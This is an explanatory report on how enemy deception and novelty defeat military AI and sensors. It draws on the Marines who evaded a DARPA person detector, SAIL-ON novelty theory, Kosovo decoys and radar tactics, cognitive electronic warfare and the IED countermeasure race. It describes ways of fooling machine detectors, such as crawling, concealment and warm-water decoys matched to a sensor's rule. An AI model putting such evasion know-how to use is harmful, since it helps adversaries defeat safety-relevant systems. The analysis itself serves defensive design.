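# Enemy surprise and deception as a design requirement for military AI

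## How noise, novelty and deception differ for an AI system in the field

Military AI is software that does part of a soldier's or staff officer's work, such as picking people out of a camera feed or planning a route past enemy air defenses. Some of it learns from examples, and some of it relies on a description of the world that engineers wrote in advance. Both kinds work well while the world roughly matches the examples or the description, but in war the enemy has every reason to change that. US defense planners have come to treat enemy surprise and deception as a design requirement, much as bridge builders treat wind, although an enemy, unlike wind, can study the system.

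Much of the research comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies, universities and military laboratories to find out whether something can work at all. The US government founded DARPA within months of the Soviet Sputnik launch to prevent or create strategic surprise, as DARPA's Matt Turek recounts in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*. A DARPA result becomes a binding requirement, which a weapon must meet before a service buys or fields it, only when somebody with authority over the weapon writes it into a contract, test plan or directive.

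### What a detector and a planner take for granted

To build a person detector, engineers collect images and label each one "person" or "no person". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a loss function, a single number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies this as supervised learning. Before deploying the detector, the engineers test it on labeled images that they kept out of training. If it finds 95 of the 100 people in those images, they report a detection rate of 95 percent.

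That figure estimates how well the detector will do on more images of the same kind. The test images usually come from the same cameras and the same weeks as the training images, and show people behaving in much the same way. Training doesn't give the software a concept of a person. The algorithm learns whatever patterns separate one set of images from the other, and if everyone in the images walks upright, an upright walking shape may be most of the pattern there is to find. The assumption that people walk upright comes from the data, not from an engineer, and the test can't expose it because the test images share it.

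A classifier also has a fixed list of possible answers. When a new disease appears in medical images, or a new species in wildlife photographs, an ordinary classifier assigns it to one of the classes it already has (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). A detector with only two answers has to label everything "person" or "no person".

The assumptions in planning software are easier to see. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by Navy researchers, describes a simulated mission in which an AI agent flies a fighter jet against an ammunition store while avoiding two surface-to-air missile launchers. In the agent's earlier missions, the missiles always have the same range and the jet gets through. The experimenters then lengthen the range, so the missiles can reach the jet on a route that used to be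 safe. The agent does not detect the change and keeps losing aircraft, whereas a human planner might lose only one or two before noticing it.

### The Marines and the robot

The best-known story about such a failure comes from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) by Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, who managed a DARPA program called Squad X. In DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), Root and others explain that the program gave infantry squads ground robots and small aircraft with cameras, radar and electronic surveillance gear to scout ahead and watch the flanks. The program also worked on software to detect people approaching the squad.

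Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the exercise from the book and an interview with Scharre. For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day, Root told them that anyone who could touch the robot undetected would win. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 meters, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and another stripped a fir tree and walked behind it with little more than his smile showing. Root told Scharre that of the eight Marines who took part, "not a single one got detected."

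The story is useful for sorting out terms, but it is an anecdote that rests on one man's recollection of one day, without published test data. A reader cannot tell how often the detector caught Marines who just walked up, how many false alarms it raised, or whether it was working properly that morning. The distance varies between retellings, and is 300 yards in WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a university profile of Scharre. Scharre also warned Task & Purpose against reading the result as a measure of what AI could do in 2023, let alone later. The exercise supports a fairly modest conclusion: a detector whose training data show people walking can miss people who do something else, and soldiers who set out to find what it misses may need less than a day.

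### Noise, shift and novelty

Noise is random variation in a system's inputs that follows a fixed pattern and isn't intended to make the system fail. Examples include grain in a night-time image and small differences between Marines' strides. More data helps because the algorithm can learn how much the inputs vary, and the test score already includes any harm from the remaining variation.

Missile ranges illustrate the difference between noise and novelty. Chadwick and colleagues propose drawing them from a bell curve centered on 50 km with a standard deviation of 2 km, and from a harder one centered on 60 km with a standard deviation of 3 km. Suppose a planner has learned the first curve. A missile that flies 51 km is half a standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary variation. One that flies 60 km is five standard deviations away, and under the first curve a flight at least that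 long would occur about three times in ten million shots. If two missiles fly that far in one afternoon, the planner should conclude that the enemy has a different missile.

Distribution shift is the broad term for any difference between the data a system trained on and the data it meets in use. A new camera, a change of season or an enemy can cause it. Scharre correctly applies the term to the Marines, but it would also describe nearly every other failure in the field.

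Open-world novelty is narrower. DARPA used the term in the name of a research program it announced in 2019, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022) quote the program's call for proposals, which defines novelties as situations that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions." The fixed missile range was an explicit assumption, and the upright Marine was an implicit one. In a "closed world," such as chess, these kinds of assumptions always hold.

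Novelty in this sense is always relative to somebody's experience. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, compare a new state of the world with everything the system has met so far, and count it as novel if even the closest match differs by more than a threshold that depends on the task. They then separate what happens in the world from what reaches the sensor and from what the software makes of it, which turns out to be useful:

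- If the change leaves no trace in the sensor's data, the novelty is imperceptible, and no improvement to the software alone will catch it.
- If the trace is there but the software treats the input as something familiar, the novelty is ignored. The somersaulting Marines probably belong here, since they were in plain view.
- If a transmission glitch makes an unchanged scene look new, the novelty is "faux". This is noise that an eager novelty detector would report as a discovery.

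Plenty of real novelty is harmless. If engineers tell a planner that missiles reach 50 km at most, a 51 km flight breaks the assumption but will rarely change the outcome of a mission. Chadwick and colleagues call this a nuisance novelty. (Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" in a more technical sense and call harmless novelty "managed"; the plainer Navy usage is more helpful here.) Boult and colleagues show why some wrong assumptions do no damage, using a simulated cart that must balance a pole by pushing left or right. Software with the wrong value for gravity balanced the pole just as well as before, within reasonable limits. A steady sideways force that the software did not account for made it fail, and stronger forces made it perform worse. The sideways force changes which push is correct, while the change in gravity mostly does not. Measuring how unusual a situation is is therefore not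 enough. Designers also need to know whether it changes the best action, as even a cardboard box can.

### Adversarial examples, deception and surprise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. NIST adds that the altered input stays similar to the original by some measure of distance, and people often cannot see the alteration. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of such attacks in detail, mostly for small changes to digital images. All the Marines fit the broad definition, but they hardly fit NIST's, because a man under a box is not a slightly altered picture of a man walking. A defense that guarantees correct answers under small alterations therefore does not guarantee that a model will recognize a man under a box.

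Deception is a much older idea, and armies have their own definition of it. In the US Army's field manual on deception, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), the target is the enemy decision maker with the authority to do what the deceiver wants. Enemy sensors are normally just a way to reach that person. Under the manual's doctrine, a false belief is useful only if it leads the enemy to act, or refrain from acting, at the right moment.

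An automatic detector does not fit the definition very well, because it makes a small decision of its own, whether to raise an alert. For AI, it makes sense to widen the definition to any action by an opponent meant to make a system or its operator believe something false. ("Believe" is shorthand here, since a detector can wrongly output "no person" with a Marine two meters away without any state of mind being involved.) The Marines wanted the inaction described in the manual, which in their case meant no alert.

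Surprise is an event that the defender did not expect or prepare for, whether or not deception caused it. The US military counts surprise among its principles of war. The usual wording, repeated in ClearanceJobs' *Fighting on Principle* (2019), calls for attacking at a time, in a place or by a method "for which the enemy is unprepared." Deception is a good way to achieve surprise. A commander can also achieve it by luck, but the Australian Army Research Centre's *Ignorant Amateurs* considers that far less likely. Deception can also succeed without surprise, as when a defender who fully expects decoys still fires at the wrong launcher.

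### Where the terms overlap

Novelty depends on what the system has encountered before, and deception depends on the opponent's intent, so either can occur without the other.

| Case | Assumption it breaks | Novel to the system? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain like the rain in the training data | None | No | No |
| The first dust storm | The sensor can see across the street | Yes | No |
| A decoy launcher of a type common in the training data | None | No | Yes |
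| Somersaulting Marines | People approach on their feet | Yes | Yes, of the detector |
| Marines under a box | A person's outline is visible | Yes | Yes, of the detector |
| A Marine behind a fir tree | Things that look like trees are trees | Yes | Yes, and perhaps of a distant human |

The entries for the Marines are judgments, and some are open to argument. Somersaulting hides nothing and would not have fooled a human guard, so calling it deception means accepting that an opponent can deceive a machine in full view of everybody else. The box is ordinary concealment, badly done by human standards. The fir tree is the oddest case because the image may have been nearly familiar while the situation was new. The training images may have included many trees, but presumably none with a Marine behind it, coming closer. Software that looks only for unfamiliar images could miss this.

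Whether the day counts as a surprise is also arguable. Root had invited the Marines to cheat, so somebody expected them to try, but their particular methods were new, at least to the software.

Whether a decoy is novel also depends on the agent's training. Chadwick and colleagues list a launcher that turns out to be a decoy among the novelties for their simulated jet, which it is for that agent. After training on a thousand missions with decoys, the agent would no longer find them novel, but they would still be deceptive because the enemy places them to draw missiles.

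### What changes when someone chooses the input

An opponent can do serious damage without novelty. Suppose a detector finds everyone except people who crawl, and one person in a hundred in the test images crawls, so the detection rate is 99 percent. If crawling doubles for some innocent reason, the rate drops to 98 percent. An enemy who finds the gap will have everyone crawl, and the rate drops to zero, even though the test data included crawling. The test score doesn't predict this drop because it is an average over cases in the proportions the testers collected, and the enemy can change those proportions.

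Scharre made much the same point to Task & Purpose, saying that the military's environment is inherently adversarial and that people can always evolve. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said that even with systems that do well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do." Games provide a clearer example than war. Holder and colleagues note that strong Go programs lose to unusual encircling play, and that opponents can now use AI to search for such weaknesses. They are also wary of tests in which a system's designers invent the surprises, since the designers will almost certainly have anticipated them. That concern doesn't apply to the Marines, who had not built the robot.

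DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), the announcement of SAIL-ON, somewhat puzzlingly lists an adversary's surprise actions in the same sentence as fluctuating weather and unfamiliar terrain, as conditions that troops face and AI handles badly. Chadwick and colleagues similarly use a single entry in their list for a jet sensor that breaks and one that the enemy has compromised, both sending false data. For one mission the grouping is reasonable, because the planner has the same bad data in either case and needs to stop relying on it. Over ten missions the difference matters. The problem of a broken sensor is mostly solved once the crew has learned to discount it, but an enemy who controls the sensor can notice that the crew is discounting it and send different false data.

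## Decoys, camouflage and radar deception before deep learning

Armies were deceiving sensors, and the people who read them, long before anyone worried about AI. By the 1980s planners had a fairly settled account of how deception works. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of military deception, published the best-known version in 1982, in a paper and a book that Bell and Whaley reissued in 1991 as *Cheating and Deception*. Whaley divided deception into hiding the real and showing the false, with three methods for each. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project, still uses this scheme to sort Russian propaganda.

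| Purpose | Method | What the deceiver does | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the real | Masking | Makes the thing invisible | Burying a missile launcher |
| Hide the real | Repackaging | Makes it look like something else | Dressing a tank as a haystack |
| Hide the real | Dazzling | Makes it hard to pin down | Flooding a radar with strong random signals |
| Show the false | Mimicking | Copies something that exists | A small unit sending a division's usual radio traffic |
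| Show the false | Inventing | Creates something that doesn't exist | Building a dummy tank |
| Show the false | Decoying | Draws attention elsewhere | Staging a feint on the other flank |

The categories overlap in practice. A dummy tank is an invention in Whaley's scheme, but it also works as a decoy if a pilot bombs it instead of a real tank, and soldiers call it a decoy.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) turns the six methods into a procedure. The planner decides what the enemy should perceive, studies the pattern the real operation would show, and works out which features to remove or add. The false picture has to be simple, credible and consistent, and the enemy must be able to verify it from other sources. The last condition is hard to meet when the target is a human staff that compares reports, but a single automatic sensor has no other sources, so the deceiver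 only has to satisfy the sensor's rule.

Suppose a sensor reports a tank whenever an object is the right size, is warm and has a gun barrel. An enemy who knows this rule can make a decoy from a frame, a container of warm water and a length of pipe, while one who doesn't has to copy a tank in every respect. Hiding a real tank is even easier, because it only has to fail one of the three tests, for instance by sitting with its engine off until it cools. If the engineers loosened the rule so that any two features were enough, a tank crew would have to suppress two features, but a decoy would also need only two. Changing the number of features required makes one kind of deception harder and the other easier. A sensor that measures something new can help against both until the enemy learns what it measures.

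### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. Serbian commanders used deception to help their air defenses and their army in Kosovo survive the bombing.

NATO's main weapon against the air defenses was the HARM, a missile that homes in on radar signals. It follows a fixed rule, so a silent radar gives it nothing to track. Serbian crews scattered their launchers before the first strikes and kept their radars off most of the time. One US Marine commander described them transmitting for 20 seconds and then shutting down. They also linked their radars by buried cable, so that one in the north could pass an aircraft's position to missile crews in the south. This violated an assumption behind the HARM, that a working radar would be close to the missiles it served.

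NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARM anti-radar missiles. In the last week of the war, NATO could confirm that it had destroyed only three of about 25 mobile batteries of the SA-6, the missile the Serbs fired most. But limiting their radar use also made the Serbs' missiles less effective. They launched more than 800, many without radar guidance, and brought down only two aircraft. NATO's attacks on air defenses mostly succeeded in protecting its aircraft but failed to remove the threat, so it had to keep escorting its bombers until the end of the war.

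One of the two aircraft was an F-117, a stealth bomber that radar can barely detect. A force that relies on the enemy's fixed habits can also be predictable itself. NATO had reportedly sent F-117s along much the same route four nights running, so Serbian crews would have known where to look.

It is debatable whether any of this should have surprised NATO. Chadwick and colleagues, who cite the campaign to motivate their AI tests, list the silent radars among its unexpected events, but Iraqi crews had been using the same tactic against US patrols for years. The US Air Force therefore already knew of it, though it was perhaps new to some of the planners and pilots.

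The air defenses also made deception on the ground easier. NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet (about 4.6 km), mainly because of guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and from that height dummies didn't have to be very good. Serbian troops made dummy tanks out of milk-carton material and pointed the chimneys of wood stoves at the sky to look like artillery. They left containers of water in some dummies, which warmed in the sun and gave off heat like a vehicle. The Independent also describes tanks made of black logs on old truck wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO "destroyed" many times, 300 meters from a real one. The troops hid the real equipment in barns, in woods and under haystacks.

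A NATO pilot who flew in the campaign, writing for NDU Press (2019), recalls that the decoys multiplied as the war went on. The pilot also watched Serbian troops take civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules barred it from attacking, and drive them from village to village to expel the inhabitants. The troops exploited this fixed rule, which people applied, in the same way that they exploited the fixed rules of sensors.

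### How many tanks?

Nobody has settled how well the deception worked, because nobody agrees on what NATO hit. Four sets of figures compete.

| Who counted | Tanks | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian claim | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000, from a draft of the ground survey | 14 | 18 | 20 |

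The dispute became bitter when *Newsweek* accused the Air Force of suppressing the survey. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) gives the Air Force's side. The survey team was studying how well the bombs had worked. It reached the sites four weeks to three months after the strikes and counted only the wrecks that remained. Besides the 14 tanks, it found 12 self-propelled guns, which look like tanks from the air, so the comparable figure is 26. A larger group under Brigadier General John Corley then checked 1,955 pilot reports against cockpit video, satellite images, interviews and other evidence, and counted a strike as successful if at least one other source supported the pilot. The magazine traces the claim of 13 tanks to Nebojsa Pavkovic, the Serbian general commanding in Kosovo, who also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO airplanes.

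The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* breaks down 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO found 26 wrecks and accepted another 67 hits on other evidence. It attributed 19 to double reporting, could not confirm 60, and identified nine as strikes on decoys.

The nine decoys make up 5 percent of the claims, fewer than the stories about milk cartons and stoves suggest. Nine is probably a minimum, because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes may have hit decoys. So may some of the 67 that NATO accepted, since cockpit video of a bomb hitting a convincing dummy looks much like video of one hitting a tank. Checking a strike against a second source helps little if the dummy would look real there too.

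John Barry, one of the *Newsweek* reporters, replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that NATO had used 956 munitions, only 40 of them precision-guided, to get its 181 claimed hits. He also quoted the survey team's view that pilots had probably mistaken other military vehicles, and many civilian ones, for armored vehicles.

The Air Force's best argument is that the Serbs had time to haul damaged tanks away. NATO's briefers cited tracks where heavy vehicles had been dragged out, but accounts of the survey conflict, and according to one, the team found no drag marks. Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations show its tank holdings falling by only nine over the year, from 1,025 to 1,016, although a government can misreport or replace its losses. Much of the disagreement goes away if 93 is the number of tanks NATO had some reason to think it struck, and 14 the number it left as wrecks.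 The evidence supports the low figures for tanks destroyed.

Deception was only part of the reason. Clouds covered more than half the sky on most days, and NATO had no army on the ground to force Serbian troops into the open. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, was not much bothered by the decoys and said there were plenty of bombs for them. He would rather have a pilot bomb a dummy than circle within range of enemy guns to make sure the target was real. That is reasonable for an air force with bombs to spare, but less so for one that is running out.

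### Radar, jamming and signals kept for war

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond, and the pulse travels out and back, so each microsecond of delay means 150 meters of distance. An aircraft can hide its echo by transmitting strong random signals on the radar's frequency. Engineers call this noise jamming, although the noise is deliberate. The aircraft can also record the pulse and send back a copy. If it waits 10 microseconds, the radar shows a second aircraft 1.5 km farther away than the real one.

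To make a false aircraft appear in front of the real one, the jammer has to transmit before the radar's next pulse arrives, so it must predict that pulse. A radar can prevent this by varying its frequency or the interval between its pulses. The jammer then needs a way to follow the changes, and each side keeps adapting to the other. A short contest of this kind took place in Kosovo. When NATO jammed the long-range warning radars, Serbian missile crews sometimes had to switch on their own radars, which exposed them to HARMs. The crews responded by transmitting as little as possible and tracking aircraft optically. NATO aircraft used up 1,479 towed decoys, small devices on a cable that draw missiles away from the aircraft.

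Electronic warfare crews rely on a library of known enemy radars. Specialists record the radars' signals in peacetime, note the frequency and pulse pattern of each, and work out a technique for jamming it. In flight, a receiver compares each incoming signal with the library to find the matching technique. This works well against older radars. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop advanced electronic warfare (EW)* (2016) describes US aircraft as proficient against known radars on fixed frequencies.

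Militaries can respond by keeping some signals out of opponents' libraries. They hold certain settings, known as war reserve modes, back for wartime because an opponent who has recorded them can prepare for them. Rohde & Schwarz's *Improving the capabilities of cognitive radar and EW systems* describes radars with such modes as a challenge for fixed libraries. The company has an interest in making this claim because it sells equipment for testing alternatives to fixed libraries, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's word.

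Suppose the library lists a radar that transmits on 9.4 gigahertz with a pulse every 500 microseconds, but on the first night of the war the radar hops between frequencies at irregular intervals. The receiver may report an unknown signal, so the crew at least knows that it has no countermeasure. Or it may match the signal to a different radar in the library and apply the wrong countermeasure, which is worse because the crew sees no sign of the mistake.

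More data helps with noise, but the specialists could record peacetime signals for ten more years and still miss the reserve mode, because the enemy has deliberately kept it out of their sample. The enemy has a limited supply of such surprises, however. Once a radar uses its reserve mode in combat, the other side can record it and start work on a countermeasure.

The time it takes to reprogram equipment for new radar signals matters a great deal. In 1998 the US Air Force canceled several U-2 reconnaissance flights at the last minute because the aircraft's warning equipment could not recognize some radar signals from Iraq and Bosnia. Combat wings had once reprogrammed their own jammers, but by 1999 they sent new signals to scientists at the national level, and technicians could no longer update the equipment within 24 hours.

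### DARPA asks for automatic answers

DARPA set out to move this work from the laboratory into the aircraft or vehicle. In 2010 it started Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), for use against enemy radio communications. A radar program, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC), followed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for EW program to counter digitally programmable adaptive radar* (2012) reports ARC's call for proposals in July 2012. Programmable radars had made the problem urgent because their signals could be changed with new software alone, while changing an old analog radar's signals meant changing its hardware.

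DARPA wanted ARC to pick out an unknown radar signal among friendly, neutral and other hostile ones, work out what threat the radar posed, create and transmit a countermeasure, and judge from the radar's behavior whether the countermeasure had worked, all in real time. BLADE had much the same tasks for radio networks. In AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare*, Paul Tilghman, who managed the work at DARPA, compared the old method to a playbook and said that what crews meet in battle "may not be the plays that you preplanned."

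The programs covered two problems that are easy to confuse, as an engineer at the contractor BAE Systems points out in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare*. An unknown radar is missing from the library, while an adaptive radar senses its surroundings and changes its signals in response. A jammer might need to work out how to counter an unknown radar only once, but an adaptive radar can make that countermeasure ineffective in the middle of a flight.

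Judging success may be the hardest of the tasks, because the enemy controls the only evidence. If a radar goes quiet, the jamming may have worked, or the crew may have switched it off to wait, as Serbian crews did. A jammer that learns from such signs can learn the wrong response, and an enemy who knows this can mislead it deliberately. Tilghman was relaxed about mistakes, telling AFCEA that the system could correct them almost immediately and did not control a lethal weapon. That seems right for most radio jamming, but if a missile is already flying toward an aircraft, the system has to correct its mistake before the missile arrives.

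The public knows little about how well any of it worked. Six contractors had worked on ARC by 2016. DARPA picked BAE Systems to build a prototype for the second phase, according to BAE Systems' *New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats* (2014). It later added $13.3 million to the contract, according to I-Connect007's *BAE Systems Extends Cognitive Electronic Warfare Development for DARPA* (2016). BAE Systems' program manager says in Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* that the prototype characterized and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, in which the radar and the jammer respond to each other. Tests against the most advanced American radars were to come next.

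That is a contractor's account of its own success, and it includes no figure for how often the system found the right countermeasure or how long it took. Even less information is available about BLADE. Tilghman told AFCEA that testing had moved outside the laboratory and that the technology would be available in five to ten years, but he declined to discuss schedules or test methods because electronic warfare is a sensitive subject.

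## 2003 to 2016: roadside bombs and the speed of enemy adaptation

A state needs a weapons industry to develop new radar surprises, but the insurgents who fought US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan could make theirs from goods sold in shops. Their main weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb usually hidden in or beside a road. IEDs caused 60 percent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan, more than 3,500 in all, according to *How the IED Won*, a War on the Rocks article by Navy bomb disposal officer Jason Shell.

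*Rethinking IED Strategies* (Moulton, 2009) explains that electronics companies were already paying to make radios and phones smaller, cheaper and more reliable, so insurgents who bought these products in shops benefited from research they had not funded. When a countermeasure defeated one kind of trigger, the insurgents could switch to another product.

The fullest public account of the first five years is a Washington Post series by Rick Atkinson, who interviewed more than 140 people. In *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, Atkinson (2007) calls the contest a cycle of "measure, countermeasure and counter-countermeasure." Most of his interviewees were American officials, officers and contractors speaking anonymously, so the series covers the defenders' assumptions much better than the insurgents' thinking.

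### Radio triggers and the first jammers

A radio trigger lets someone set off a bomb from a distance, unless a jammer blocks the signal. Atkinson's *The IED problem is getting out of control* (2007) dates the first radio-triggered roadside bombs in Afghanistan to the summer of 2002. American troops were used to booby traps with trip wires and had no jammer they could take on patrol. Their commander, Major General John Vines, said he would take "a 30 percent solution."

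Navy specialists adapted an old jammer, the Acorn, to the frequencies of the Afghan trigger, and the first arrived that November, 45 days after the request. A retired Navy captain recalled expecting it to work for six months before the insurgents figured it out. Five years later, US troops were still using the Acorn and insurgents were still using versions of the same trigger. But the Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* says the bombers soon learned to switch frequencies. Both accounts may be true, since an old trigger still works against any vehicle without a jammer. Still, an enemy evidently doesn't always adapt as fast as defenders fear.

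The Acorn was also hard to judge, as DARPA's radar jammers later were, because when it worked, nothing happened, so the troops could not tell that anyone had attacked them.

The first jammers in Iraq were five Warlock Greens that the Army sent with the invasion force in March 2003. Planners expected Saddam Hussein's forces to blow up oil wells by radio signal, but nobody had wired the wells that way. The planners had not expected an insurgency, and they had no comprehensive plan for guarding Iraq's enormous stocks of ammunition. By that summer insurgents were attacking supply convoys with looted explosives and triggers made from low-power devices such as wireless doorbells.

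Convoys soon routinely stopped 300 yards short of anything that looked like a bomb. Insurgents then left an obvious fake in the road and hid the real bomb where the convoy would probably pull over. This took no new technology. The Americans' safety rule was sensible, but anyone who watched them for a few days could work it out.

Brigadier General Joseph Votel took charge of the Army's new IED task force in October 2003 and expected the job to take six months, maybe eight. In 2004 the military sent more jammers designed for low-power triggers, which nearly eliminated bombs with those triggers, according to Atkinson's *There was a two-year learning curve* (2007). By the following winter insurgents were using walkie-talkies, longer-range cordless phones, and pressure plates, which go off under a wheel or a boot and need no radio.

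### Watching the road and armoring the trucks

In August 2004 the Pentagon tried to detect anyone planting a bomb along a 20-kilometer stretch of highway south of Balad. The experiment, IED Blitz, watched the road with satellites, U-2 spy planes and drones. Software was supposed to compare photographs of the same spot pixel by pixel and flag any changes. Analysts assumed that insurgents needed hours or days to prepare an ambush. Based on past attacks, they predicted 60 bombs in 75 days. In ten weeks, 44 bombs exploded or were found in ground searches. An Air Force officer told Atkinson he could not say that aerial surveillance had detected any of them.

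The experiment failed partly because wind blew trash along the road, so the pictures kept changing for reasons that had nothing to do with bombs. Better filtering might have reduced that problem. Another reason was that bomb cells around Balad had cut their preparation time to two hours or less. On November 4, nearly every sensor happened to be covering the same small area, and traffic looked normal. The next images, taken two hours later, showed a crater and a burning truck. Filtering could not have helped, because no picture showed anyone planting the bomb. It is unclear whether the surveillance led insurgents to change their method, but they apparently watched drones take off from the nearby airfield. When bad weather grounded the aircraft for two days, six attacks took place on the highway.

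Engineers had designed factory-built armored vehicles on the assumption that enemies would fire projectiles from a distance, not set off explosives at point-blank range. The military spent heavily on thicker plates, and for a while casualties rose more slowly than the number of bombs. Then on August 3, 2005, a bomb buried deep under a road at Haditha blew up a 26-ton armored carrier from below and killed 14 Marines. Atkinson's *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (2007) describes a "bleak recognition" in Washington and Baghdad that such a bomb could destroy any combat vehicle the US owned. Insurgents drew the same conclusion, and over the next year attacks from below in the Marines' part of western Iraq rose from a few a month to about four a day.

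### "Put them back on the wire"

By early 2006, 70 percent of the bombs in some parts of Iraq had radio triggers. An Army intelligence officer kept a huge spreadsheet of the frequencies that insurgents used, and a Navy engineer matched them against 14 types of jammer. Specialists in the United States worked out new jammer settings and emailed them to the troops. This took weeks, and by then the officer had recorded new frequencies, as Atkinson recounts in *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop* (2007). Electronic warfare crews' libraries of enemy radars also went out of date, but Iraq's bombers changed frequencies more often than states change their radars.

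Some jammers transmitted constantly, and others listened for a trigger signal and then blocked it. Picking out trigger signals was difficult because 27 million Iraqis were using unregulated cellphones, walkie-talkies and cordless phones. One Army logistician said the military had never mapped the normal electronic noise from taxi drivers, doorbells and garage doors. Jammers also disrupted the troops' own radios, so some crews switched the jammers off. Starting in April 2006, the Navy sent hundreds of electronic warfare specialists, who made an immediate difference.

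The aim of jamming was to "put them back on the wire" by forcing insurgents to replace radio triggers with simpler ones, such as a wire running from the bomb to a person. Planners assumed that these triggers would be easier to find and that the person would have to wait close enough for troops to catch. The plan succeeded in forcing the switch. Radio-controlled bombs fell below half of the total by summer 2006 and to 10 percent by autumn 2007, while wire-triggered bombs rose to 40 percent.

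The assumptions proved less accurate. Radars that could detect a thin wire on the ground could not detect one under soil, and radars that penetrated soil gave poor images. Iraq was also littered with scrap wire. More than a quarter of the bombs now had triggers that the victim set off, either pressure plates or infrared sensors, so there was no triggerman nearby to catch. Insurgents often paired the infrared sensors with armor-piercing charges, which made up about 3 percent of the bombs and caused 17 percent of the bomb deaths. Deep-buried bombs made up 15 percent of the total and caused more than half of the coalition deaths in early summer 2007. In the first seven months of that year, insurgents carried out 20,781 roadside bomb attacks, about one every 15 minutes.

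Similarly, by 2011 jamming had led insurgents in Afghanistan to use pressure plates or wires for most of their roadside bombs, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2019). *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) collects other examples of measures and countermeasures from the war.

| Countermeasure | What it relied on | What insurgents did |
|---|---|---|
| Jammers for common radio triggers | Insurgents continuing to use those radios | Switched to another trigger at about the same cost |
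| Rollers pushed ahead of vehicles, 2006 | The roller taking the blast | Changed the layout by 2007 so that the vehicle behind was at risk again |
| Canada's mine-resistant Nyala vehicles | Charges staying the same size | Used larger charges |
| Metal detectors in large numbers | Bombs containing metal | Made bombs with little or no metal, which the coalition tried to find with radar from 2010 |

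Hardly any of these responses were new. Command wires and pressure plates are older than radio triggers, and any bomb disposal officer knew about them. Each response was new only in that it broke an assumption behind a particular defense, so even a complete list of known enemy methods would have been of limited help. The defenders also had to know which of their tools would stop working when the enemy switched methods.

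### Did the countermeasures work?

Good data support the optimistic reading that countermeasures worked. In Iraq, the number of attacks insurgents needed to cause one casualty rose from five to 20, according to War on the Rocks. In both wars, the share of bombs that troops found and cleared before they exploded rose from 40 percent in the earliest months to 60 percent by the end of 2011. Shachtman (2011) writes in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War* that the Pentagon bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion, and that they "eventually robbed the Iraq insurgency of its most potent weapon." ITT, the contractor that supplied most of the jammers, had invited Shachtman to hear the story, but the collapse in the use of radio triggers in Iraq supports the claim.

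Shell reads the same record pessimistically. In Afghanistan, the number of attacks per casualty fell from 14 to 11 through 2010, so bombs were becoming more effective. A $265 device could disable a $525,000 armored vehicle. Even if insurgents needed 20 devices for one success, they would spend $5,300, about 1 percent of the vehicle's price. This comparison counts only the price of the devices, and its most important omission is the insurgents' risk of capture or death. Still, it shows why making the bombs less effective didn't make them too expensive to use.

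Insurgents could also offset the higher find rate by planting more bombs. If troops find 60 of every 100 bombs instead of 40, the number that explode falls from 60 to 40. Insurgents can bring it back to 60 by planting 150 bombs instead of 100. Afghanistan saw a much larger increase. DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* (2010) reports that bomb incidents there rose from 2,677 in 2007 to 8,994 in 2009.

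Trebbi and colleagues had the best data, declassified military records of 94,679 IED events in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. These included 36,681 explosions, 43,420 bombs that troops neutralized and 14,578 finds of bombs or parts in storage. Allowing for location and season, they found no decline over those years in the likelihood that a bomb would explode. When a bomb did explode near coalition troops, it was about as likely to hurt someone in 2014 as in 2006, despite years of better armor. Shell reports a rising find rate, but starts with the first months of the wars, and much of the gain may have come before Trebbi and colleagues' records begin. Atkinson reports that troops in Iraq at first found only about one bomb in ten, but that by February 2004 they were stopping about half, and that the proportion then barely changed for three years.

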